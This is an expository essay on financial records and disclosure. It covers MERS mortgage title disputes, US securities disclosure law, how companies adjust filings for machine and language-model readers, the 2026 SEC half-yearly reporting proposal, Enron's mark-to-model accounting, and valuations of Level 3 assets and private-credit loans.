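These disputes were about who could collect the debt, and most did not concern whether the borrower had paid. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that for the most part banks were not evicting people who deserved to stay. Levitin answers that a borrower agrees only to a foreclosure sale that follows the proper legal procedure, and that lenders already charge more where borrowers have stronger procedural protection. A borrower also needs to know whom to pay or negotiate with.

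Levitin thinks the new system moved costs from making deals to enforcing them. Banks that assembled securitizations saved on paperwork, while investors took on the risk that a foreclosure would fail. Investors could not price this risk because the deal documents looked the same as before. If he is right, requiring each buyer to check and record its claim would have exposed errors in transfers sooner. The Massachusetts cases are a reason for some caution, because buyers could also neglect these steps under the county system.

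### De Soto's economic facts

De Soto saw the mortgage disputes as part of a much larger failure. He is best known for arguing that the poor in developing countries cannot borrow against their homes because no register shows that they own them. In a magazine essay, de Soto (2011) applies the same idea to rich countries.

In the nineteenth century, De Soto writes, people recorded who owned land or owed money in local arrangements that outsiders usually could not see. Reformers replaced these with "public memory systems", such as registers, titles and balance sheets, which followed common rules and were open to everyone. A stranger could then find out what a borrower owned and owed before deciding whether to lend. He calls the result "economic facts". He considers ratings only opinions, because nobody can test them for truth in the same way.

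De Soto argues that Americans and Europeans had spent twenty years destroying these facts. His first example is MERS, and he quotes Peterson's estimate that about 60 percent of US home mortgages were in its name. Peterson took that figure from a 2007 newspaper article, and Arnold's figure in 2010 was about half of active loans. De Soto's other examples include credit default swaps (contracts that insure a lender against default), debts that companies moved off their balance sheets, Lehman Brothers' unreported borrowing, and exemptions that let banks avoid valuing assets at market prices.

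In 2008 the US Treasury planned to buy banks' troubled assets, but soon put money into the banks directly instead. De Soto thought this change showed how much information had gone missing. American friends told him that nobody knew how many of the troubled assets there were, who held them or how to value them.

The economist Arnold Kling, writing on Econlib (2011), thought the argument was overstated. He agreed that securitization let loans change hands faster than the official record of who held them was updated, but he did not think the whole crisis was a failure of property rights, because there had also been many bad lending practices. He also wondered whether accounts become less accurate before a crisis or are always inaccurate, and downturns merely expose the inaccuracy. De Soto's essay does not settle this, because it gives no measure of how accurate the records had been earlier.

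### Did poor records cause the crisis, or slow the recovery?

In an earlier essay, de Soto (2009) made his strongest claim, that the real cause of the crisis was the loss of trust in the paper that represented the loans, "not the bad loans" themselves. He reasoned that defaults on about 7 percent of subprime mortgages, worth perhaps $1 trillion, could not alone explain paper losses of more than $50 trillion. This is a reasonable account of how a panic spreads, since a bank that cannot tell who has losses may stop lending to everyone. But it does not explain why lenders made the bad loans.

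A complete county register would probably not have stopped them. It would have shown that E held the mortgage, but not whether the borrower could afford it. Peterson cites a former subprime lender's estimate that brokers had encouraged fraud in about 70 percent of the applications they submitted in the mid-2000s. County recorders never saw those applications. Peterson calls MERS one contributing cause, alongside brokers who were paid for volume, careless rating agencies and weak regulation.

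MERS may also have contributed by making loans cheaper to sell. *Did technology contribute to the housing boom?* (Lewellen and Williams, 2021) used Massachusetts land records and found that the introduction of MERS expanded lending, mainly by nonbank lenders to low-income borrowers. Those loans also had higher foreclosure rates. In *Discussion of*, the economist James Vickery (2019) doubted an earlier draft's claim that MERS caused the expansion. He argued that joining was cheap, so it was unclear why other lenders would forgo the business by staying out, and that investors may have joined just when they already wanted more of these loans. Even if the effect is real, a cheap electronic register open to the public could also have produced it.

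Other technology also made lending easier. In *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018) describe how computer models led lenders to accept borrowers with larger debts relative to their incomes. They think this had little effect on house prices by itself, but may have let the boom grow by helping borrowers and lenders act on their belief that prices would keep rising.

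The claim that poor records slowed the recovery has better support. The best evidence comes from a July 2014 ruling by Maine's supreme court, *Bank of America v. Greenleaf*. The court read a sentence in Maine's standard MERS mortgage as giving MERS only the right to record the mortgage, not to assign it. The ruling made about a third of the state's pre-2008 mortgages difficult to enforce, because their current owners had to get new assignments from the original lenders. Ahsin (2022), in *Black Box, Greenleaf*, reports that foreclosures fell by 25 percent. Creditors sold only about half of the bad loans they would otherwise have foreclosed on.

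Ahsin then compared lending elsewhere in New England by banks that had made many MERS loans in Maine and banks that had made few or none. The more exposed banks cut this lending by 21 percent. They cut only loans they meant to keep, which they might have to enforce themselves. New loans were not at risk, because a lender could fix the problem by changing a few words, so the banks had apparently become less confident that courts would enforce mortgages at all. Small banks and non-bank lenders replaced some of the lost lending.

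This working paper studies a ruling that came years after the crisis, so it shows that doubts about enforcement can reduce lending, but not how much they reduced it after 2008. Levitin thought unclear title was one reason investors had bought very few new securities backed by home loans without a government guarantee, even as the market for securities backed by commercial mortgages revived. But those investors had also just lost a lot of money on bad home loans.

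Slower foreclosure can reduce credit even where the records are good. *Crises in the Housing Market*, a review of housing research, warns that forcing banks to delay foreclosures, for example by requiring them to go to court, often makes them lend less. Procedures that states adopted to protect borrowers may therefore have caused some of the slow recovery that critics blamed on MERS.

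## Company disclosure since 1933, and what changed when machines began to read it

A shareholder, unlike a mortgage lender, has no collateral and usually never meets the company's managers, so must rely largely on its published accounts. In the United States, two laws from the 1930s still determine most of what companies must publish. For decades only people read the accounts, but investors now also use software to read them, and companies have changed how they write.

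### What the Securities Acts require

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public to register them first and give buyers a prospectus, which describes the business and includes financial statements certified by an independent accountant. If the registration statement is materially false, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the banks that sold the securities and the accountants who certified the figures. The buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

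The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended disclosure to shares that were already trading. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and made companies listed on a stock exchange file regular reports. Neither act lets the SEC stop a sale because the business looks bad, so a company may sell shares in a hopeless venture if it describes the venture truthfully.

The main reports today are the annual Form 10-K, the quarterly Form 10-Q, and Form 8-K, which companies file after certain important events. Anyone can read them for free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains that a false or incomplete 10-K can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies.

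### How outsiders spot a failing firm

The chair maker in the earlier example hid a loss of 10 by recording 15 of its running costs as equipment. A full set of accounts makes this harder, because three statements have to agree. The income statement would still show a profit of 5, but the cash flow statement would show that the firm paid out 10 more than it took in, and the balance sheet would show 15 of new equipment. An auditor could ask to see the equipment, and an analyst could ask why the firm needs so much more of it than another furniture maker that follows the same accounting rules and makes the same number of chairs.

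In 1968 the finance scholar Edward Altman tested how well such comparisons identify companies heading for bankruptcy. He took 33 manufacturers that had gone bankrupt and 33 similar ones that had not, and combined five ratios into one score. Four of the ratios are working capital, retained earnings, operating profit and sales, each divided by total assets. The fifth is the market value of the shares divided by the firm's debts. Using the last accounts before each bankruptcy, the score classified 95 percent of the firms correctly. Using accounts from a year earlier, it identified 72 percent of the failures. Altman had fitted the score to these firms, so it would probably be less accurate on new ones.

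Audited accounts can still be badly wrong. In 2001 and early 2002 the telephone company WorldCom, like the chair maker, recorded expenses as assets, in its case about $3.8 billion of network fees. Its outside auditor missed this, but its internal auditors found it by tracing entries through the ledgers. An outsider might have found the published figures suspicious, but the proof was in books that only insiders could open.

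### Would good companies disclose anyway?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published arguments implying that the disclosure law may be unnecessary. Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each manager knows the company's value and can prove it at no cost. If every manager stays silent, investors will pay the average, 50, so managers of companies worth more than 50 disclose their value. Investors then realize that a silent company is worth between 0 and 50, and pay only 25. Now the managers of companies worth more than 25 disclose too, and this continues until every company worth more than 0 has disclosed voluntarily and investors assume that a silent company is worthless.

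This breaks down if proof costs money, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. If an audit costs 10, companies worth less than 20 will stay silent, and investors will pay 10 for each of them, which is their average value. A company worth 20 gets 10 whether it pays for the audit or stays silent. A worthless company can therefore raise as much money as one worth 19, even though error correction depends on finding the worthless one.

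It also breaks down if some managers don't know what their company is worth, a case Ronald Dye modeled in 1985. Suppose half of them don't know, and investors can't tell which half. A silent manager may be hiding bad news or may have no news. In this example investors would pay about 41 for a silent company, so managers who know their company is worth less than that can stay silent and pass for managers who don't know.

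Companies also withhold information to keep it from rivals. A company that publishes its profit on each product shows competitors which products to copy. Its figures also help investors judge other companies in the same industry, but it earns nothing for this, so it will tend to publish less than investors as a whole would like. AI may increase the risk from rivals. Cao and Chen (2025), in *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI*, warn that AI tools can infer a company's strategy from job postings, earnings calls and other material that companies had not considered sensitive.

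Even the original argument assumes that managers tell the truth when they disclose something. Companies could make their statements credible by hiring auditors, but auditors need a reason to be honest, and investors who are lied to need courts. Voluntary disclosure also depends on supporting institutions, though perhaps fewer of them.

### Evidence on mandatory disclosure

The first well-known test went against the SEC. George Stigler, in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), compared large new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28 with issues from 1949–55 and followed each for five years. In both periods, buyers of common stock lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did somewhat better after that, and their results varied much less. Stigler suspected that the law had kept risky new companies out of the market. Irwin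 Friend and Edward Herman disputed his data and thought the comparison favored the SEC. The 1920s and the 1950s differed in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the law's effect.

George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) instead compared companies over the same period. About 62 percent of the New York Stock Exchange companies he studied had published their sales before the 1934 act, so only the other 38 percent had to start disclosing them. He found no significant difference between the two groups' share returns around the time of the change. But both groups came under the new law at once, and most of the companies that had kept their sales secret already published a balance sheet and their net income. Benston's test could therefore show that investors did not much value the added sales figure, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the law.

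In 1964 Congress made a change that was easier to study. It extended regular reporting to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. At first this covered those with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared these companies with listed ones, which had been filing for decades. The most affected companies had abnormal returns of about 3.5 percent in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply, and of between 11.5 and 22.1 percent from the law's first proposal to the date it took effect.

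The larger estimate is less certain, because many other events can move share prices over so long a period. Part of the gain may also have come at the expense of managers, who have less room to spend on themselves when shareholders can watch them. Still, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in a shorter version of the article that the benefits to shareholders substantially outweighed the cost of compliance. Allen Ferrell's *Mandated Disclosure and Stock Returns* (2007), a separate study of the same change, found that over-the-counter shares became dramatically less volatile.

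These results may fit with Benston's. By the 1920s the New York Stock Exchange was a busy market where investors had other ways to learn about companies. Investors in over-the-counter shares had fewer, so the law would have added most to what they knew.

Enforcement of accounting rules seems to matter more to investors than which rules a company follows. When many countries adopted the same international accounting standards in the 2000s, Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz studied whether shares became easier to trade (*Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, 2013). They found little effect across the countries as a whole. The improvement they did find came in five European countries that had also strengthened enforcement of financial reporting at about the same time. Companies there that faced the new enforcement but did not switch standards showed a similar improvement.

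### Figures with tags

People have long used computers to analyze accounts, but someone first had to copy the numbers out of the filings. In 2009 the SEC began requiring companies to use a standard format called XBRL, which attaches a tag to each figure. The tag identifies the number as, for example, revenue in dollars for the year ending 31 December. A program can then compare thousands of companies without guessing which line of a table to read.

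At first companies filed the tagged figures separately, so the machine-readable copy could contain an error that someone reading the ordinary report would never see. Under rules from 2018, companies put the tags in the report itself, so people and programs now work from the same figures. Anyone can select a number on the screen to see its tag and check, for example, that revenue of $10 million hasn't been tagged as $10 billion.

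Tags may also lead companies to disclose more. Elizabeth Blankespoor (2019) found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to tag them in detail. But Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White (2014) found that in the first year, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around annual reports from companies that had to use tags. They suggest that large investors gained an advantage because they could process the new data and small ones could not.

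### Words chosen for a machine

Besides figures such as sales and debts, a 10-K contains a lot of prose in which managers explain the year's results and describe the risks ahead. Investment firms score this prose with software, and Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* whether companies write differently as a result.

"How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening" measured machine readership from the SEC's records of who downloaded each filing. It counted any internet address that fetched filings from more than 50 companies in a day as a machine. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. To predict how many machines would read a new filing, the paper used recent machine downloads of the company's earlier filings, because the new filing's wording could not have affected those. As a second measure, it used the share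 of the company's stock held by investors equipped with AI.

Companies that expected more machine readers made their filings easier for programs to process. The measure of this covered how easily a program could separate tables and numbers from the text, whether tables had clear headings, whether the filing contained everything it referred to, and whether it used standard characters. In the 2020 working paper, an increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in this measure. Downloads by people had no meaningful relationship with it. Trading also began sooner after a filing when many machines read it and its format suited them. These formatting changes don't harm people who read the report on a screen, and clear table headings help them too.

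The changes in wording are harder to defend. Programs of the period measured tone mainly by counting words on a list. Many used a general list from Harvard that classed words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative, although they are neutral in an annual report. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial writing, and it became the standard. People's sense of which words sound negative did not suddenly change that year, so Cao and colleagues could use the new list to separate writing for machines from writing for people. They tracked how often companies used the new list's negative words relative to the Harvard list's. Until 2011, companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed parallel trends. Afterwards, the companies with many machine readers cut back on the new list's negative words.

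After Google released BERT, a language model that judges words in context, in 2018, companies with many machine readers also began to avoid the tone that BERT scored as negative. Cao and colleagues found stronger effects among companies that gained more from sounding positive, such as those that needed outside money, and among those that faced less risk of a lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have restrained the practice somewhat. The working paper also reports that managers of companies with many machine readers sounded more positive and excited on earnings calls, according to software that scores voices.

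A company might write, for example, "The plant suffered losses after its largest customer terminated the contract." Three of those words, "suffered", "losses" and "terminated", are on the 2011 list. The company could instead write "The plant's results reflect the end of its largest customer's contract", which is also true, and a program that counts words would score it as neutral because it contains no words from the list. But a person who read only that version would not learn that the plant lost money. Cao and colleagues measured format, tone and trading rather than how well people understood the filings, so the harm to human readers is an inference from the change in wording. The inference is reasonable because managers use this prose to explain the figures.

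A person can check whether a figure tagged as $10 million of revenue is correct, but can't check tone in the same way. An investor who thinks a company should have written "suffered losses after" instead of "reflect the end of" will struggle to prove the sentence false, and the company has broken no rule about which words to use. So although tagging makes figures easier to dispute, a company that tunes its prose to an algorithm removes warnings and gives investors little they can challenge.

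### Language models as readers and writers

A large language model does not count words from a fixed list, so a company cannot protect its score just by avoiding certain words. But the company can run a draft through the same sort of model that its investors use and revise it until the summary is favorable. The response to BERT suggests that companies would do this if it benefited them.

Companies have started to use language models to write for them. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated from changes in word frequencies that models had helped write up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. Press releases have looser rules than 10-Ks, so the share in filings may be lower. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which uses a language model to classify British annual reports,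 cites Chiu's (2025) concern that machine-written disclosures change who the author is and how reliable the text is. Managers stay legally responsible for a filing whoever drafts it, but when a model does the drafting, people at the company may no longer have to decide what went wrong that year.

Models that read filings can be useful if people check them. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used one to sort passages about AI in SEC filings by whether they reported actual use. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about AI grew about sixfold in number, but those reporting use grew only about threefold, so their share fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. An investor who counted mentions would have greatly overestimated the growth in reported use. The SEC has fined some companies for "AI-washing" (exaggerated claims about AI).

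The model also misclassified some passages. When people audited a sample of its classifications, the corrected share of passages reporting use was nearly five percentage points higher, a large correction for shares of this size. People could do this audit because the passages were in ordinary English. If companies wrote filings that only models could interpret, investors could still compare one model with another, but would find it harder to tell which was right.

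### The proposal for half-yearly reports

The SEC required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. On 5 May 2026 it proposed letting companies choose to return to half-yearly reports. A company would tick a box on its annual report and then file one new Form 10-S in place of three 10-Qs, according to The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). The new form would require the same information as a 10-Q but cover six months, and companies would have the same 40 or 45 days to file it. An auditor would review the figures but not fully audit them, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*.

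The table shows when outsiders would first see a new loss in a report from a large company whose year ends in December. The second row assumes that the company takes all 60 days allowed to file its annual report.

| Loss begins | Quarterly reports | Half-yearly reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | about 10 May | about 9 August |
| 1 July | about 9 November | about 1 March |

The delay is three to four months. Companies would still have to report certain important events on Form 8-K, but a business that slowly loses money may have no such event to report.

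Supporters expect companies to save money and attention. The SEC put the savings at more than $200 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). That averages roughly $40,000 for each of the 4,700 or so companies on US exchanges. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, also wants to reverse a long decline in the number of listed companies, which was about 7,800 in 1997. The other main argument is that quarterly reports make managers think too much about the short term. Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025) quotes a 2018 article in which Jamie Dimon and the investor Warren Buffett complained about short-term thinking in markets, but they were criticizing quarterly earnings forecasts and said they did not oppose quarterly reports.

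Research offers evidence both for and against frequent reporting. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) found that American companies cut investment substantially when they had to report more often between 1950 and 1970. But Renhui Fu, Kraft and Huai Zhang (2012), studying the same decades, found that more frequent reports reduced the information gap between investors and made it cheaper for companies to raise money. Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014. The Los Angeles Times reports that studies found no major difference in performance among the companies that switched to half-yearly reports, and that many others kept reporting quarterly because investors wanted it.

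Opponents include the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and the Investment Adviser Association. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports their warning that information gaps would widen. Large funds can buy other data, such as card payments, to follow a company between reports, but small investors mostly cannot. *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll* (Cohn, 2026) covers a survey in which most investors preferred quarterly reports. Counts of the public comments vary widely. The Los Angeles Times gave more than 5,000, while The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?* gave about 37,000 by early July, many of them form letters. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly claims more than 200,000, with 99 percent against, and says that Atkins attributed the opposition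 to a misunderstanding.

Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, defended the proposal by arguing that companies will choose how often to report and investors will signal whether they approve. This resembles the 1981 argument that silence exposes weak firms, and it has the same problem. Investors cannot easily tell whether a company that stops reporting quarterly is hiding a loss or merely saving money. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* expects most large and medium-sized companies to keep reporting quarterly, partly because their lenders' contracts often require it. Small companies would then be the most likely to switch. They tend to have the fewest analysts following them, much like the over-the-counter companies whose shares rose when disclosure became compulsory in 1964. The cost argument may also weaken as AI does more of the drafting. Jason Moser, an analyst at the Motley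 Fool who opposes the change, told The Daily Upside that AI can already help produce earnings reports "at the click of a button".

Atkins also wants companies to report on fewer subjects. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Trump’s sheriff of Wall Street said in his address* (2026), he would limit disclosure to what could reasonably influence an investor's decision, and he called an 80-page section on risks "crazy" because too much disclosure can hide things. He has a point about human readers, who may well miss a serious warning on page 60. Length is less of an obstacle for an investor who uses a language model, which can search all 80 pages in seconds, but no model can find a fact the company left out.

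In November 2026 the SEC proposed that a company should usually have to report the pay of two executives, down from at least five. The proposal would also raise the threshold for reporting an executive's perks from $10,000 to $150,000, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects the SEC to finalize some of its major disclosure proposals in early 2027 and warns that a later administration could reverse them.

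## Enron, Level 3 assets and private credit: values that come from a model

Some figures in a company's accounts record money that changed hands. Others are estimates of what something is worth, and a disclosure rule can make a company publish an estimate but can't ensure that it is right. Accountants have three main ways to value an asset. Historical cost is what the company paid for it, minus wear and any losses the company has recorded. Mark-to-market uses the price at which the same thing trades today. Mark-to-model uses a calculation when there is no observable market price.

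American accounting rules call the second and third methods fair value. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes those rules, defined the term in its Statement 157 of 2006. Under that definition, quoted in the Journal of Accountancy, fair value is what a seller would receive for the asset in an orderly sale on the day of measurement. Deloitte's *10.5 Fair Value Hierarchy* explains that the rules sort the inputs to the valuation into three levels.

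| Level | Input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted price for the identical asset in an active market | A listed share |
| 2 | Other inputs that outsiders can observe | A bond valued from the prices of similar bonds |
| 3 | Inputs that outsiders cannot observe | A private loan valued from the lender's own forecasts |

A single unobservable input puts the whole value in Level 3 if it matters enough to the result.

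### A profit from a lower discount rate

Suppose a contract will pay a company $10 million at the end of each year for 20 years. Money due later is worth less today, so the company values the contract by dividing each payment by (1 + r)^n and adding up the results. Here n is the number of years until the payment arrives, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that a buyer would demand for waiting and taking the risk.

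| Assumptions | Value today |
|---|---|
| 20 years of payments, 8 percent | $98.2 million |
| 20 years of payments, 6 percent | $114.7 million |
| Customer leaves after 5 years, 8 percent | $39.9 million |

If the company cuts its discount rate from 8 to 6 percent, the contract's value rises by $16.5 million. Under mark-to-model accounting, the company records that increase as profit for the year, although the customer has paid nothing more. The third row shows that a wrong guess about how long the customer will stay can affect the value much more than the discount rate does.

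A company that records a contract's whole value when it signs has no profit from that contract left to report in later years. To report growth the next year, it has to sign bigger contracts or use more generous assumptions.

### How Enron came to value its own contracts

Enron began as a pipeline company and by 1990 was also selling natural gas under long-term contracts. Jeffrey Skilling, who ran its gas finance business, wanted to record the expected profit on each contract at signing. Enron asked the SEC's staff to accept this and assured them that the values would not depend heavily on subjective judgment. On 30 January 1992 the staff replied that they would not object.

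The assurance was plausible for gas due in the next year or two, because traders on an exchange quoted prices for it. Nobody quoted a price for gas due in 20 years, so Enron's employees estimated one. Enron later used similar methods in businesses that had hardly any market prices.

Its deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster was one of these. In July 2000 the two companies announced a 20-year agreement to send films to people's homes over Enron's network. They tested the service in a small number of households. Enron recorded a profit of $53 million on the venture in the last quarter of 2000 and about $58 million more in the next quarter, although the technology was not working well and the deal never made money. The companies ended their partnership in March 2001.

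To record these profits, Enron sold most of the venture's future income to a partnership financed largely by the Canadian bank CIBC. A sale to an outsider is normally good evidence of value, but Enron had privately assured the bank that it would get its money back, so the price was weak evidence of what anyone thought the films would earn.

Investors could read part of this record in Enron's filings, which disclosed how much of its profit came from gains it had not yet received in cash. In 2000, these gains made up more than half of its pre-tax profit. Jonathan Weil wrote about such gains at energy traders in a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2000. The investor James Chanos read the article, went through Enron's filings and bet against the shares. He later told Congress that Enron was earning only about 7 percent on its capital, probably less than its cost of capital.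 But neither man could check an individual valuation, because the filings did not include the price forecasts behind it. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, could ask for those forecasts, and it approved the accounts.

Enron's shares traded at about $83 at the end of 2000, which valued the company at more than $60 billion. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* recounts that in the autumn of 2001 Enron announced a $1 billion write-off and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its hidden finances. Enron restated several years of profits in November and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

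Clayton, Scroggins and Westley (2002), in *Enron*, argue that the market worked because it uncovered the deception. That is true of Chanos, who profited from reading Enron's filings closely. But most of the people whose job was to check Enron missed the problem or kept quiet, and Healy and Palepu (2003), in *The Fall of Enron*, trace this partly to the incentives of the market's intermediaries. The correction also came only when Enron was running short of cash, as it did for the chair maker whose lenders believed its books.

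Enron's restatement mainly concerned partnerships that it had wrongly kept out of its accounts, so the case is an imperfect test of model values. But the two problems were connected, because modeled profits that brought in no cash left Enron needing to borrow, and the partnerships helped it hide the debt. In 2002 FASB's emerging-issues panel barred companies from recording a profit when they signed an energy trading contract unless observable market data supported it.

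### Model values in the financial crisis

Statement 157 took effect for most companies in financial years that began after 15 November 2007, just as trading in mortgage securities was drying up. Banks had valued many of these securities from dealers' quotes or recent sales of similar ones. When the quotes disappeared, the banks turned to models and moved the securities to Level 3. Citigroup moved about $53 billion of assets there between the end of 2007 and the first quarter of 2008. Such a move can be honest, and investors can at least see from the label that the value now depends on the bank's own assumptions.

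Banks complained more about the market prices that remained, because they feared a spiral. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and must keep capital of at least 8 percent of assets. If it writes its assets down by 2, it has assets of 98 and capital of 6. To get back to 8 percent without new capital, it must sell assets worth 23, which leaves it with 75. If its sales push prices down, other banks have to write down the same kind of asset, and then they sell too.

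In April 2009, under heavy pressure from Congress, FASB issued FSP FAS 157-4, new guidance on markets where activity had fallen sharply and on sales that were not orderly (Lorman, *FSP Addresses Inactive Markets and Distressed Transactions*, 2009). It did not change the treatment of Level 1 prices. If a desperate fund had sold a bond at 60 while a bank's model valued the same bond at 85, the bank now had clearer grounds for giving the 60 little weight.

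There was little evidence that market values had deepened the crisis. *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (Laux and Leuz, 2009) concluded that they were unlikely to have made it much worse. It found little sign that accounting caused any fire sales that may have occurred, and the evidence suggested that banks were overvaluing their assets rather than undervaluing them. The SEC had reached a similar conclusion about the American bank failures of 2008 in a study for Congress. *What the financial crisis teaches us*, a later review, reports that research since then has also found that fair-value accounting was not to blame. One reason is that banks carried most of their loans at cost, so falling market prices did not change the reported values of those loans.

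Valuing assets with models did delay the reporting of some losses. *The Timeliness of Accounting Write-downs by U.S. Financial Institutions* (Dushyantkumar Vyas, 2011) compared banks' write-downs with the fall in traded indexes that tracked similar mortgage assets. The write-downs came later than the indexes implied, and later still at institutions with more complicated assets.

But defenders of models have a good case that the indexes fell too far. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed private mortgage-backed securities up to 2013 and found that those originally given the top rating lost only 2.3 percent on average. A bank that valued such a security at 90 in early 2009 may therefore have been closer to what it would eventually pay than the market price was during the panic. This average doesn't justify valuing a bank's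 worst securities at 90, however, and a bank that had to sell would have received the panic price anyway.

An honestly updated model is better than historical cost, which keeps panic and optimism out of asset values but can hide a loss for years. A bank that lent $100 on a 30-year mortgage at 6 percent would still show about $100 in its books after market rates rose to 12 percent, although a buyer would pay only about $59 for the loan. American savings and loan associations were in roughly this position around 1980, and many stayed open long after they were insolvent. *Fair Value Accounting Continued* (Jiang, 2024) summarizes a model by Alexander Bleck and Xuewen Liu in which historical cost accounting lets managers conceal their actions until the market crashes.

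### How investors priced Level 3 assets

If investors doubt values that come from a model, they should pay less for a company whose assets are valued that way. Researchers test this by estimating how much a bank's share price rises with each additional dollar of assets at each level.

Chang Joon Song, Wayne Thomas and Han Yi studied banks' quarterly reports from 2008 in *Value Relevance of FAS No. 157 Fair Value Hierarchy Information* (2010). A dollar of Level 3 assets added less to a bank's share price than a dollar of Level 1 or 2 assets. The discount was smaller at banks with stronger governance, such as more independent boards, which suggests that investors were judging the people behind the models as well as the assets. Beng Wee Goh and colleagues (2015) found a similar discount between 2008 and 2011 that shrank as markets calmed.

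This test is hard to run on bank shares because banks hold large amounts of loans at cost, and those with many Level 3 assets may have had other problems in 2008. Alastair Lawrence, Subprasiri Siriviriyakul and Richard Sloan avoided part of the difficulty in *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2016) by studying closed-end funds, which carry nearly all their assets at fair value. They found that investors valued Level 3 assets about as highly as the funds' other assets. The discount on banks may therefore have reflected fear about banks in a crisis more than general distrust of models.

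Even a correct discount is a limited remedy. Investors apply it to a bank's Level 3 assets together, so they undervalue an honest bank with good models because they suspect other banks, and they may discount a bank with inflated values too little.

### Private credit and the same loan at several prices

Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, is the largest new group of assets valued by models. Estimates of its size depend on what they include. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026) cites a figure of about $3.5 trillion worldwide, while the financial writer Larry Swedroe puts it at roughly $2.1 trillion. Most of these funds don't have to publish what they hold. Business development companies (BDCs), which lend mainly to mid-sized firms, are an exception. They file their holdings with the SEC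 every quarter, as the Boston Fed's *Early Warning Signals in Private Credit?* explains.

Private credit loans hardly ever trade, so the lender values them by discounting the payments it expects. Suppose a fund lends 100 for five years at 10 percent interest. It first calibrates its model, which means choosing inputs that reproduce the price it has just paid. Here a discount rate of 10 percent gives a value of 100. If lenders later demand 12 percent for similar risks, the loan is worth 92.8. A manager who argues that 11 percent is enough for this borrower can report 96.3 instead, because there is no market price to check the figure against.

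Calibration would have stopped much of what Enron did. A contract that costs nothing to sign starts with a value of zero, so the model cannot produce a profit on the first day. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Statement On Fair Value Measurement And Disclosure Considerations* compares calibration to zeroing a scale before weighing something. Calibration gives less protection later, when the borrower's condition has changed and the manager has to choose new inputs.

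Several BDCs often hold pieces of the same loan, so outsiders can compare their valuations, which the industry calls marks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What's a billion-dollar loan really worth?* (2026) reports that FS KKR Capital and two rivals published very different values for the same loan to Medallia, a software company.

Such gaps are unusual. Swedroe's *Same Loan, Different Marks* describes an August 2026 paper in which Alexandra Dogaru of UC Berkeley compared the marks that different funds gave the same loan in the same quarter, using 97,092 marks on 8,730 loans at 110 BDCs. For the median loan, the highest and lowest marks differed by 0.02 points per 100 of face value, but in the 1 percent of cases with the widest gaps, they differed by at least 11.69 points. The marks agreed best on healthy loans, where investors need them least. When the typical mark on a loan fell below 95,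 the share of cases with a gap of more than 5 points rose from 6 to 17 percent.

Dogaru also found a motive for some of the disagreement. Borrowers short of cash sometimes pay "in kind", by adding the interest to the loan balance. The fund counts this as income, and nearly all the BDCs whose contracts she could read pay their managers a fee on it. Funds that relied more on in-kind income put higher values on the same loans. The average effect was only about a quarter of a point for a fund that relied on it heavily, but it was larger for loans in some trouble. Among loans that only one fund held, the funds with more in-kind income later made larger markdowns, which suggests that their higher values did not come from knowing more about their borrowers.

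The effect disappeared when an auditor was checking the accounts and returned in the quarters after the audit. Dogaru could see this because funds end their financial years at different times, so one holder of a loan may be facing its annual audit while another is filing an unaudited quarterly report. The pattern is good evidence that somebody able to contest a figure can change it, though it depends on 16 funds, most of them from two groups of managers. Having more holders did not reduce the effect, as a fund sharing a loan with eight others marked it up about as much as a fund sharing it with one.

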